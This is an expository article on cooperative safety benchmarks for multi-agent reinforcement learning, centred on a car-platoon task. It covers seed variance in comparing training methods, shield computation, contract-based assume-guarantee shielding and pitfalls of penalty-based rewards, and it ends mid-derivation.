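# Cooperative safety benchmarks for multi-agent control and the paired comparison of policies

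## What is compared: policies, training methods, reward and safety

Cooperative safety benchmarks are simulated tasks in which several controllers must do a job together while keeping a safety rule that none of them can always keep alone. Researchers use them to test ways of training safe controllers, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. One of the simplest is the platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another at short, controlled gaps. In a three-car platoon, the simulator drives the front car, partly at random, and two trained controllers drive the cars behind it. The followers earn more reward for shorter gaps, but they break the safety rule if they touch the car ahead or fall too far behind it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli,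 2026) uses a version in its experiments in which each gap starts at 10 and must stay above 0 and below 20.

Each follower is an *agent*, something that observes and acts. The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment, namely the speeds, gaps, damage and time elapsed. At every step each agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, and the agents' choices together form the *joint action*. Two followers with three options each therefore have nine possible joint actions. An *episode* is one drive from start to finish, here at most 60 steps and fewer if a violation ends it. A *policy* is the fixed rule, usually a trained neural network, that an agent uses to choose actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to every available action in every state. The *joint policy* consists of all the agents' policies.

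*Return* is the total reward from one episode, and *team return* is its sum over the agents. Chance plays a part in every drive, and rewards far in the future usually count for a little less, so the standard yardstick for a joint policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted team return from the starting state $s_0$:

$$J_{s_0}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{n} R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

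Here $n$ is the number of agents, and $R^i$ is the reward of agent $i$ when the joint action $a_t$ takes the state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ is the average over all randomness when the agents follow $\pi$. Adalat and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for the platoon, so a reward fifty steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as an immediate one.

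*Cost* is a count or other measure of safety violations, kept separate from reward. Researchers set different requirements on it, so "safe" can mean quite different things in two papers. The most common convention is to limit the average. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for single simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) count a policy as safe if its mean cost per episode stays below 25. Adalat and colleagues use a much stricter rule, which must hold on every course of events that the policy could produce with any probability above zero, so a single possible collision, however unlikely, disqualifies the policy.

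### Why the safety is cooperative

Adalat and colleagues give a simple example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe combination is both choosing 1, and the team's reward is highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | safe | safe |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A central controller that picks both actions plays (1,0). Suppose instead that the agents act separately, and each may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does. Agent 1 can't choose 1, because agent 2 might also choose 1, and agent 2 can't choose 1 for the same reason. That leaves only (0,0), so the team can't reach (1,0), even though it is both safe and best.

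Better training would not make (1,0) available again. If each agent has its own list of permitted actions, the agents can take any combination of them. Since (1,1) is unsafe, at most one list can include 1, and someone has to decide in advance which list that is. A promise settles this. Once agent 2 commits to 0, agent 1 can safely be allowed both actions, which makes (1,0) available again and still rules out (1,1).

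The platoon has the same structure. The three-car version derives from the platoon in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), who point out that a car cannot by itself prevent the car behind from running into it. In their model, a crash brings both cars to a standstill, and a stationary car can no longer keep its distance to the car in front. The middle car can therefore guarantee its distance to the car in front only if it may assume that the rear car will not hit it. Both groups build such assumptions into shields, components that remove unsafe actions before an agent can take them.

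Anyone who compares controllers should therefore score the joint policy, because a follower that is perfectly safe with one partner may be unsafe with another. A method can also avoid all violations by forbidding so much that the team never reaches (1,0).

### This policy, or this way of training?

Suppose a laboratory trains the two followers once with method A and once with method B, sends each pair through a thousand test drives, and finds that A's pair scores higher. With that many drives, the laboratory can be fairly confident that A's pair of trained policies is better than B's. But it has only one observation per method for judging whether method A tends to produce better policies than method B.

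An operator about to install a controller cares only about that controller, not the others that different training runs might have produced. A researcher who recommends a training method is making a claim about policies that nobody has trained yet. Confusion arises when a paper's experiments cover particular policies but its conclusions are about the training method.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to the subspecies the rat comes from. One agent is not enough to describe an algorithm, just as one rat is not enough to describe a subspecies. They trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small task in which a car has to climb a hill. The most common return was about −450, but a minority of agents reached about −250.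 The mean was about −425, which describes neither group well. Two laboratories that each trained DQN once on this task could therefore report returns about 200 points apart.

Comparing two training methods means comparing two distributions of policies. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) defines the quantity of interest as $\epsilon = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, the difference between the two algorithms' mean performances over all the runs they could produce. An experimenter has only a sample of those runs.

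### The statistical terms

Say that a method has produced three pairs of followers, one per training run, with average returns of −30, −40 and −50. (Returns in the platoon are negative because the reward takes the form of a penalty on long gaps.)

- The *mean* is the sum of the results divided by their number: −40.
- The *standard deviation* measures how far single results typically lie from the mean: 10.
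- The *standard error* measures how far the mean itself would typically stray if one repeated the study; it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, here 5.8.
- A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the mean, calculated so that 95% of repeated studies would produce a range containing the true mean: here roughly −65 to −15.
- A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if in truth there were none.

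The interval is so wide because three results give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The usual calculation (Student's t) allows for this by multiplying the standard error by 4.303. With ten results the multiplier drops to 2.262, as Patterson and colleagues note. More runs shrink the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the mean, towards zero, but the standard deviation settles at its true value because it measures how much the method's results vary between runs. Patterson and colleagues also warn against reading a p-value as the chance that the finding is wrong. They cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, results with p = 0.05 were wrong as often as 26% of the time.

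These formulas produce an interval whatever the numbers measure, whether they come from three training runs or three thousand test drives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning in the later stages of model training, lists several standard deviations that people mix up: the spread across independent runs, the variation between saved versions of a policy within a run, and the variation inside a single evaluation. Only the spread across independent runs can support a claim about how many runs a comparison needs.

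### The layers of chance

The *training seed* is the number that starts the random number generators of one training run. It typically determines the network's initial weights, the actions the agent tries while learning, and the order in which it processes its data. *GzDRL* (2026) isolates the seed's effect by training an agent on a simulated hovering task five times with one training seed and five times with different seeds. The environment seed, settings and hardware were fixed, and every saved policy was scored on the same 20 episodes. The learning curves of the same-seed runs coincided, while those of the different-seed runs spread widely, which only the training seed could have caused.

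Variation between runs of the same algorithm can look like a difference between methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and compared the groups as if they were different methods. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

The *environment seed* fixes the random events of one simulated episode, such as when the front car brakes. Even with that seed fixed, a policy that chooses actions by probability can behave differently twice in the same situation, and outside a simulator no situation recurs exactly. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, reports that the same trained policy scored differently on re-test and that different training seeds gave different policies. With one training method, a policy from one seed reached the ball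 in 7 of 10 episodes and a policy from another seed in 2 of 20.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these layers separately. The study trained two kinds of network on a small grid task, 30 training seeds each, and replayed every finished policy three more times on the same 64 maps. A map here plays the part that a traffic scenario plays in the platoon. For $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ evaluations per map, the variance (the square of the standard error) of a method's mean score is

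$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} \left[+ \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}\right]$$

The numerators are, in order, real differences between training seeds, the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps, evaluation noise, and differences in map difficulty. The bracketed term drops out when both methods face the same maps and the claim concerns only those maps, but it must be included for any claim about untested maps.

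Only $n_s$ divides the first term, so adding test episodes does not reduce it. This is the most important point for a comparison of methods. In a made-up example that ignores the map terms, the standard deviation is 5 between training seeds and 20 between test episodes. Three training runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 3.1. A hundred times as many episodes reduce it only to 2.9. Twelve training runs with 25 episodes each reduce it to 1.8, with the same total of 300 episodes as the first design.

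More evaluation helps where evaluation noise dominates. Reveron-Fonseca found that this noise made up 25% of the between-seed variance in the gap between the two networks' final success rates, and 76% of the variance in a yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task. Replaying the same saved policies changed that verdict for 8 of 30 runs. The task had no safety cost, but a verdict of "safe" that depends on whether a measured cost falls just above or just below a limit has the same form and is probably fragile in the same way.

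| Question | What the experimenter must repeat | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this trained policy better than that one? | Test episodes, with fresh environment seeds | Both trained policies |
| Does this method tend to give better policies than that one? | Training from scratch, with fresh training seeds | The settings of both methods |
| Does the result carry over to new kinds of situation? | Maps, layouts or traffic scenarios | The rule for choosing them |

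Some recent papers are careful to distinguish comparing policies from comparing training methods. *TANDEM* (2026) trained one policy per method, all from the same training seed, and tested each on the same 100 episodes, whose environment seeds were not used in training. It states that its significance test compares these particular policies and that the results are conditional on the one shared training seed. *LocusRL* (2026) compared two training set-ups on a miniature form of poker, with three training seeds per set-up and 60 games per policy. This produced 360 recorded games, but the paper counts only three replications. The researchers also found that an earlier evaluation had accidentally reused random streams from training, so they scored the same six policies again on a fresh schedule.

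Researchers can also give both methods the same seeds and analyse the paired differences. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) applies this design to multi-agent simulation. Pairing can make each seed more informative, but three seeds still give only three paired differences.

### Why more reward is not enough

Average reward measures only what the reward function scores, so a method can raise it by taking risks that the safety rule forbids. This can still happen when the reward includes a penalty for violations, because a small gain on every ordinary step can outweigh the penalty for a rare crash in the average.

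In Adalat and colleagues' platoon task, the penalty for a crash is 100. If a policy crashes once in 200 episodes, the penalty lowers its average return by about 0.5, and slightly shorter gaps between vehicles in the other 199 episodes could make up for that.

Tomilin and colleagues show the same thing with a simulated robot that collects goals in an arena full of hazards. Under PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, the robot reached 33 goals in one episode by going straight through the hazards. Under CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever cost exceeds the limit, it reached 31 in one episode and steered around most of them. These single episodes are only illustrations, but the full benchmark uses ten training seeds per method and 128 test episodes, across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. PPO stayed within the cost limit in 12% of these 24 settings. PPO-Lagrangian,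 a variant that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, stayed within it in 96% but earned the highest reward among the safe methods in only two settings. P3O, which increases its penalty when violations occur, earned the highest reward among them in eight settings but broke the limit in 29%. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates, meaning that none does at least as well as the others on both reward and safety and better on one of them.

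## Mathematical proof: shields in the car platoon benchmark

No number of test drives can show that a crash is impossible. If a pair of followers completes 1,000 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 0.3% per episode, the usual 95% upper limit for zero events in 1,000 trials. A proof can rule out a crash if it starts from a correct description of the cars. The car platoon is a good example because its rules are simple enough to check part of the proof by hand.

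### The platoon, step by step

Brorholt and colleagues built the original platoon, and Adalat and colleagues made a smaller version of it. In both versions, a car's acceleration is −2 when braking, 0 when coasting and 2 when accelerating.

| | Brorholt and colleagues | Adalat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3 or 10 | 3 |
| Speeds | −10 to 20 | 0 to 2 |
| Each gap must stay between | 0 and 200 | 0 and 20 |
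| Followers try to achieve | a small total distance to the car ahead | short gaps without violations |
| After a crash | both cars stand still | penalty of 100, and the episode ends |

In the original, the lead car is equally likely to brake, coast or accelerate when its speed is moderate. Braking gets double weight above a speed of 10, and accelerating gets double weight when the car is rolling backwards.

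The two groups number the cars in opposite directions. Here car 0 leads, car 1 follows it and car 2 is at the rear, so $d_0$ is the gap between cars 0 and 1, and $d_1$ is the gap between cars 1 and 2. In Adalat and colleagues' version, each gap changes by the average of the speed difference before and after the step:

$$d_i^{\text{new}} = d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_i + u_i^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the speed of the car in front minus the speed of the car behind, and each step lasts one unit of time. Suppose both cars are moving at 2 with a gap of 10, and the lead brakes to 0 while car 1 holds its speed. The speed difference goes from 0 to −2, so the gap shrinks by 1, to 9. If car 1 now brakes, the difference goes from −2 back to 0 and the gap settles at 8. If car 1 holds its speed for another step and then brakes, the gap drops to 7 and settles at 6, so the one-step delay reduces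 the final gap by 2.

### Computing a shield

A shield works like a table that lists, for every state, the actions an agent may take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presented an algorithm that computes shields from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The algorithm does not require information about how the learning method works internally.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the computation as a game between the agent and an environment that always does its worst:

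1. Mark every state that already violates the safety rule.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force a marked state next, whatever the agent does. These states are dangerous even though nothing has gone wrong yet.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new. The unmarked states form the *winning region*.
4. In each state of the winning region, permit only those actions whose every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

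This example uses only the front two cars of the small platoon, cars 0 and 1, and assumes that each starts at a speed of 0 or 2. One action takes a car from standstill to its full speed of 2 or back, so at every step each car effectively chooses a next speed of 0 or 2. A state consists of the two speeds and the gap between the cars. With four combinations of speeds and 19 whole-number gaps strictly between 0 and 20, there are 76 states that don't yet violate the rule.

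The first backward pass marks two of these 76 states. In one, the lead has stopped, car 1 is moving at 2, and the gap is 1. Even if car 1 brakes, it uses up the last unit of gap and touches the lead. In the other, the lead is moving at 2, car 1 has stopped, and the gap is 19. Even if car 1 accelerates at once, the gap reaches 20 if the lead keeps going. A second pass marks nothing further, so the winning region has 74 states. Some of the resulting permissions are:

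| Situation | Car 1 may |
|---|---|
| Both cars at 2, gap 1 or 2 | only brake |
| Both cars at 2, gap 3 to 17 | do anything |
| Both cars at 2, gap 18 or 19 | coast or accelerate |
| Lead stopped, car 1 at 2, gap 2 or 3 | only brake |

At the starting gap of 10, the shield removes no actions, and it lets car 1 drive at full speed three units behind the lead. The original platoon needs many more backward passes because a car moving at 20 metres per second takes ten seconds and 100 metres to stop, so danger begins long before the gap closes.

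Adalat and colleagues use the shield as a mask that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. A shield can instead overwrite unsafe choices after the policy makes them. Könighofer and colleagues explain that overwriting is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, but that a careless implementation credits the reward to the action the agent chose rather than the one it carried out.

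### Assumptions about the car behind

A single shield for a whole platoon requires one table covering all the cars, and that table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one for three cars and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation complete. When they cut the maximum gap from 200 to 50, the computation finished in 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the followers on the same reduced problem took 3 seconds. Separate shields also need no communication between the cars while they drive.

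But only the rearmost car can have a separate shield without further help, because any other car could be hit from behind and lose control over its own gap. Letting a car observe the gap behind it doesn't help, because it still can't stop the car behind.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this with *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique for proving a large system correct in small pieces. The notation $\langle A\rangle\, C\, \langle G\rangle$ means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ as long as assumption $A$ holds. For three cars and the smaller limits, the argument is

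$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\ \text{car 2}\ \langle 0<d_1<20\rangle \qquad \langle 0<d_1<20\rangle\ \text{car 1}\ \langle 0<d_0<20\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\ \text{cars 1 and 2}\ \langle 0<d_0<20 \ \text{and}\ 0<d_1<20\rangle}$$

The statement below the line follows once the two above it are proved. Car 2's guarantee is that it keeps its gap, with no assumptions. For car 1, the algorithm deletes from the model every move that car 2's guarantee rules out, then computes a shield in what remains. For a longer platoon, it repeats this step car by car towards the front. The argument is not circular, because no car relies on a guarantee that depends on its own guarantee. All followers observe the same things and obey the same rule, so a single shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, worked for all nine followers in a ten-car platoon.

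People still have to supply the promises. These are obvious in the platoon, but Brorholt and colleagues call finding them in general "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

The order also helps with learning, because with the shields in place a follower's observations depend only on the cars ahead of it. The followers can therefore train one after another from front to rear, in the opposite direction to the safety argument, and each trains against traffic that behaves as it will in deployment. Brorholt and colleagues tested this on the ten-car platoon with ten repetitions, evaluating every policy over 1,000 episodes. They measured the total distance between cars, where lower is better. The shielded followers never violated the rule, and their total distance fell as low as 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving.

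Brorholt and colleagues also trained the platoon without a shield, using MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams, and a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. Many of these policies still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mostly because of the penalties. The best one reached 16,854, well below anything the shielded followers achieved, but it kept the cars very close together, at the risk of a crash. The shielded and unshielded platoons used different learning algorithms, so the shield doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that guaranteeing safety worsened performance. A later section discusses how to compare a proven method with an unproven one.

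### Certifying all the promises at once

In some teams there is no natural order, because each agent needs a promise from the other. Such circular promises can be empty. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with nine neighbouring traffic lights. Each controller promises to keep its own junction uncongested if the neighbouring junctions are uncongested. If all nine junctions are jammed, every controller has kept its promise, because none of the conditions holds. Induction over time solves the problem. If all junctions start uncongested, and every step from an uncongested network leaves it uncongested, congestion never begins.

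Adalat and colleagues build their method on the same idea, using a *contract*, which is a tuple of promises, one per agent. They write the promises in a restricted form of linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "next". The algorithm builds a monitor for each promise, a small automaton that follows the episode and enters a permanent bad state once the promise can no longer be kept. A combined state $x$ records the traffic and the status of every promise.

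The certification resembles the computation of a single shield, except that it looks for a separate list of permitted actions for every agent. It starts with $W_0$, the set of all combined states, and shrinks it step by step:

$$W_{k+1} = \{x : \text{no promise is broken in } x,\ \text{and some } R^1\times\dots\times R^n \text{ satisfies } \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_k \text{ for every } a \in R^1\times\dots\times R^n\}$$

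$R^i$ is a non-empty list of actions for agent $i$, and $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ is the set of all states that could follow $x$ after the joint action $a$. So a state stays in the set only if the agents can choose independently from their lists and every combination is safe. This requirement ruled out (1,0) in the earlier two-agent example until one agent made a promise. When the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region. Adalat and colleagues call a contract certified if its promises together imply the team's safety rule and the starting state lies in the winning region. If several sets of lists would work, the algorithm takes the one with the most permitted actions.

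In the platoon benchmark, the extra promises that a contract may contain are called "conservative follow" and "smooth lead". For example, in the front-pair calculation, when both cars are moving at 2 with a gap of 2, the follower has to brake because the car ahead might. If the car ahead promised not to brake on this step, the follower could hold its speed and keep the short gap. Car 1 could make that promise to car 2 whenever its own distance to the unpredictable lead is at least 4, or at least 3 if the lead is moving at 2. The promise restricts car 1 and gives car 2 more freedom. Whether this increases the team's reward depends on how the cars drive.

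For this reason the method does not simply pick the contract that permits the most actions. It builds a library of certified contracts before training and lets a *bandit algorithm* choose among them, meaning an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs. In the platoon, the followers drive ten episodes under one contract, the algorithm records the average team return, and then it chooses again. Once it has tried every contract $C$, it picks the one with the highest value of

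$$\hat{\mu}_C + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(1+\max\{1, \sum_{C'} N_{C'}\}\right)}{N_C}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_C$ is the average return under the contract, and $N_C$ is the number of times the algorithm has used it. The second term favours rarely used contracts, and $\beta$, which is 1 for the platoon, sets how strongly. Because the policies keep improving during training, old returns become misleading, so the algorithm multiplies all earlier counts and sums by 0.95 after every block of episodes. With this discount, the counts never add up to more than 20. The platoon library has 22 contracts, so the algorithm compares them using, on average, less than one block of recent evidence each. Adalat and colleagues prove that the algorithm's choices are safe, but state that they have no proof that it converges on the best contract.

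### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

The central theorem applies to any certified contract. If the team begins in the contract's starting state and every agent always chooses from its own list, then the team stays in the winning region forever, every agent keeps its promise, and the team's safety rule holds in every possible course of events.

The proof is by induction. The starting state is in the winning region, because certification requires it. The lists of permitted actions were chosen so that, from any state in the region, every combination of permitted actions leads only to states in the region. No promise is broken in any of these states, and the promises together imply the safety rule. The argument does not depend on how well the agents have learned, so it covers the first episodes of training as well as the finished policy.

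Another theorem covers switching between contracts. It requires that each episode start in a state its contract covers, that all agents use that contract's lists for the whole episode, and that switches happen only between episodes. Changing contracts mid-episode could leave the cars in a state where they cannot keep the new contract's promises.

Each agent must also be able to work out its own list of permitted actions from the contract in force and what it has observed. This can fail when agents see too little. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tested shields on two agents that moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. When the agents could see two cells in every direction, the more permissive of two shields always left a safe action available. When they could see only their own cell, it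 left none in 32.5% of the runs. There were no collisions in either case, but an agent with no permitted action can't do its job.

The most important assumption is that the finite model of the environment is exact for safety. Adalat and colleagues require that the model preserve every outcome relevant to the promises and correctly represent whether the promises and the safety rule hold in each state. The guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. If the lead car brakes ten times as often as expected, the guarantee still holds, because the shield already allows for braking at every step. The guarantee fails if the lead car or a follower can do something that is impossible in the model.

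Weak brakes are a simple example of how a valid proof can fail to protect real cars that differ from the model. The model assumes that car 1 can reduce its speed by 2 per step, but in this example its real brakes manage only 1. Both cars are moving at 2 with a gap of 3, so the shield lets car 1 hold its speed. The lead car then brakes to a stop, which leaves a gap of 2. In the model, car 1 can now brake and stop with one unit to spare. With the weaker brakes, the gap falls to 0.5 after one step and to 0 after the next, and the cars touch.

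Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. Two members of the contract team, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, address this problem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026). They write that the usual requirement of known safety-relevant dynamics is "seldom met in practice". Their method uses sampled data to estimate a range for each unknown probability, then computes a shield against the worst values in those ranges. This gives a weaker guarantee that, with a chosen level of confidence, the probability of a violation stays below a chosen limit. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities could break the safety requirement.

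*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by updating the shield while the agent learns. It still assumes that the designer knows all the states and which transitions between them are possible. The contract proof also depends on that list of possible transitions. In the example of the weak brakes the list is wrong, so better estimates of the probabilities of the listed transitions would not have prevented the crash.

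### The 2026 experiment

Adalat and colleagues tested their method in six environments with 15 variants of learning algorithms. Eight variants have no shield, although three of these try to limit violations during training. Five have ordinary shields, and two have contract shields. Comparing Shielded-IPPO with Contract-IPPO best isolates the effect of contracts, because in both, every agent trains its own policy with PPO and only the lists of permitted actions differ. Shielded-Joint-PPO, in which one central controller picks all the actions, is an upper reference for reward.

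The following table shows how many contracts the search considered and how many it certified. In an "ordinary decentralised shield", each agent has its own list of actions and relies on no extra promises.

| Environment | Safety rule | Considered | Certified | Stricter than the rule | Ordinary decentralised shield for this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | Yes |
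| Flatland (trains) | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to load food and fails | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | Yes |
| Connector (routing on a grid) | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | No |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | No robot blocks a loaded one in the queue | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | No |

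Three of the environments have no ordinary decentralised shield, for related reasons. In Connector, an agent can't force a teammate off its reserved route. In RWARE, a robot carrying a shelf and the robot blocking it sometimes have to make matching moves on the same step, and neither has a move that is safe whatever the other does. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through, and the third could be trapped if either steps off.

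The platoon has an ordinary decentralised shield here. The impossible case that Brorholt and colleagues found probably concerned a car whose rear neighbour was free to do anything, which would explain the apparent contradiction. In the 2026 platoon, both followers have shields from the first step, and the front-pair calculation shows that each can protect its own gap whatever the car ahead does. The platoon therefore doesn't need contracts to be safe, and their purpose here is to get more reward out of safe driving.

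The count of 22 certified contracts probably overstates how much choice the bandit algorithm has. Only one of them requires more than the safety rule. Since every certified contract must imply the rule, the other 21 presumably amount to the same requirement, divided differently between the two followers, and should permit the same or nearly the same actions. Pressure Plate has only one certified contract. The list of 12,001 candidates is also incomplete. The search was set to stop at 12,000, so it apparently reached its limit and may have missed better contracts.

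Each setting ran three times, with training seeds 0, 1 and 2 and a million steps per run. In the platoon, where an episode lasts at most 60 steps, a run has at least 16,600 episodes. Training in the platoon took no longer with contracts (Contract-IPPO, 0.73 hours on average) than with ordinary shields (Shielded-IPPO, 0.77 hours). These times don't include building the library beforehand.

Adalat and colleagues conclude from the reward curves that, wherever an ordinary decentralised shield is possible, contracts improve reward and bring it close to that of Shielded-Joint-PPO. The curves show the mean over the runs with a 95% confidence band, smoothed for display. The appendix adds complete learning curves, violation counts and data on how often the shields intervened. It contains no paired test, although all methods used the same three seeds and the differences per seed would have been easy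 to report. The claim about reward therefore rests on comparing curves by eye, each averaged over three runs. A later section discusses how much can be concluded from three runs.

The other three environments support a narrower conclusion. RWARE and Connector have no ordinary decentralised shield in the experiment, so the results can show that contracts make decentralised shielding possible, but not that they improve on an existing version. For Pressure Plate, the researchers gave the ordinary methods a substitute that never lets the runner enter a door or go beyond one. The task is to reach the goal through those doors, so the substitute rules out success by that route before training starts. A higher reward for contracts there would be weak evidence of how well the two methods learn.

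### What remains for experiment

Having only three runs does not weaken the safety claim for the shielded methods, because the theorem covers every seed and episode, including those not run. Violation counts are still useful, since a single violation under a certified shield would reveal an error in the program or a mismatch between the simulator and the model.

The proof establishes almost nothing about reward. Adalat and colleagues do prove that restricting agents to the contract library sacrifices no reward in principle if the best safe policy complies with at least one of its contracts, but they don't prove that a particular library contains such a contract or that training would find the policy. In Yang and Yoshida's grid experiment, two shields both eliminated collisions when the agents could see two cells away. Both agents reached their targets in 92.9% of runs under the permissive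 shield, but in only 5.1% under the cautious one, which often made agents stay where they were. A proof of safety doesn't distinguish between these two shields, so showing that one shielded method is better than another requires measuring reward, over enough training runs to separate the effect of the method from variation between random seeds.

Checking whether the model fits real cars also requires measurements, such as brake tests. Adalat and colleagues derive their shields from the rules of the same simulated environment in which they train and test, so their simulation results would be the same even if real brakes were half as strong as the model assumes.

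## Simulated benchmarks and small-scale vehicle tests

Most methods for training safe teams lack a proof like the one for the shielded car platoon. During training, their designers can discourage violations by subtracting a penalty from the reward or setting a limit on a separately measured cost. They can also put a filter between the policy and the vehicle to correct dangerous actions just before they happen, and some combine these approaches. They then count violations in simulated episodes. The main tasks differ in what counts as a violation and in whether the reported reward already includes safety.

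| Task | What the agents control | Violation | Reward includes safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon catch-up and slow-down | Eight vehicles in a line | A gap below 1 m | Yes |
| Mixed platoon | Two automated vehicles among human-driven ones | A gap shorter than 0.3 seconds of driving | Yes |
| Speed-limited multi-agent MuJoCo | The joints of one simulated robot | The robot exceeds a speed limit | No |
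| Transport | Three robots that push a package | The package comes within 2 cm of an obstacle | No |
| Navigation | Four robots that travel as a group | The group spreads out too far to stay in contact | No |
| Traffic | The flow from six districts into a city centre | Too many vehicles in the centre | No |

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest approach replaces the task reward $r_t$ with

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - p\,c_t$$

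where $c_t$ is the violation at step $t$ and $p$ is a penalty that the designer fixes in advance. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, built two early platoon tasks this way. Their subject was communication between agents, and they explicitly left safe reinforcement learning out of scope.

Eight vehicles drive for 60 seconds and make a decision every tenth of a second. The policy doesn't set the acceleration directly. It picks one of four settings for a simple driver model, which determine how strongly the vehicle reacts to its gap and to the speed of the vehicle ahead. In the catch-up task, the first vehicle starts with a gap three to four times too long and has to close it. In the slow-down task, all vehicles start at between 22.5 and 37.5 metres per second and have to slow to 15 over 30 seconds. At each step, a vehicle with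 gap $h$, speed $v$ and acceleration $u$ loses

$$(h-20)^2 + (v-v^*)^2 + 0.1\,u^2$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed. A gap below 1 m counts as a collision. It costs every agent 1,000 and puts the platoon in an "absorbing" state, which it can't leave for the rest of the episode. During training, an extra cost of $5(10-h)^2$ applies whenever a gap drops below 10 m.

Chu and colleagues compared six methods, which differ mainly in what neighbouring vehicles tell each other, and tested the trained policies on 50 further episodes. No method had a collision in the catch-up task. In the slow-down task, every method did:

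| Method | Average return | Episodes with a collision, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| FPrint | −697.9 | 8 |
| NeurComm | −934.7 | 13 |
| CommNet | −950.8 | 12 |
| ConseNet | −1,038 | 23 |
| DIAL | −1,112 | 16 |
| IA2C | −2,209 | 50 |

ConseNet had a higher return than DIAL but crashed in seven more episodes, so a reader who saw only the returns would pick the less safe method.

The paper also reports average gaps and speeds, but only for episodes without a collision. FPrint's averages therefore cover 42 episodes, ConseNet's cover 27, and IA2C has no averages. The starting speed varies between episodes, so the excluded episodes are probably the harder ones. If so, the averages for a method that crashes often come from an easier set of episodes.

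### Two traps in reading reward

When the reward contains a penalty, the difference in return between policies A and B has two parts:

$$\text{difference in return} = \text{difference in task reward} - p \times \text{difference in violations}$$

Suppose policy A earns an average task reward of −40 and crashes in 10% of episodes, while policy B earns −45 and never crashes. Which one has the higher return depends on the size of the penalty:

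| Penalty per crash | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −42 | −45 |
| 100 | −50 | −45 |

Each policy drives the same way in both rows. In the second row, B scores 5 less than A on the task but makes up 10 by not crashing, so its lead of 5 doesn't mean that it does the task better. Readers can separate task performance from safety only if the paper reports task reward without the penalty, with violations alongside it.

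The other trap arises when a crash ends the episode. Say that every step costs 1, an episode lasts 60 steps, and a crash costs 20. A full safe drive then returns −60. A policy that crashes at step 10 loses 10 for the steps and 20 for the crash, so it returns −30. The crash has doubled as an exit from 50 costly steps. In general, ignoring discounting, a crash at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode raises the return whenever

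$$p < \bar{c}\,(T-t)$$

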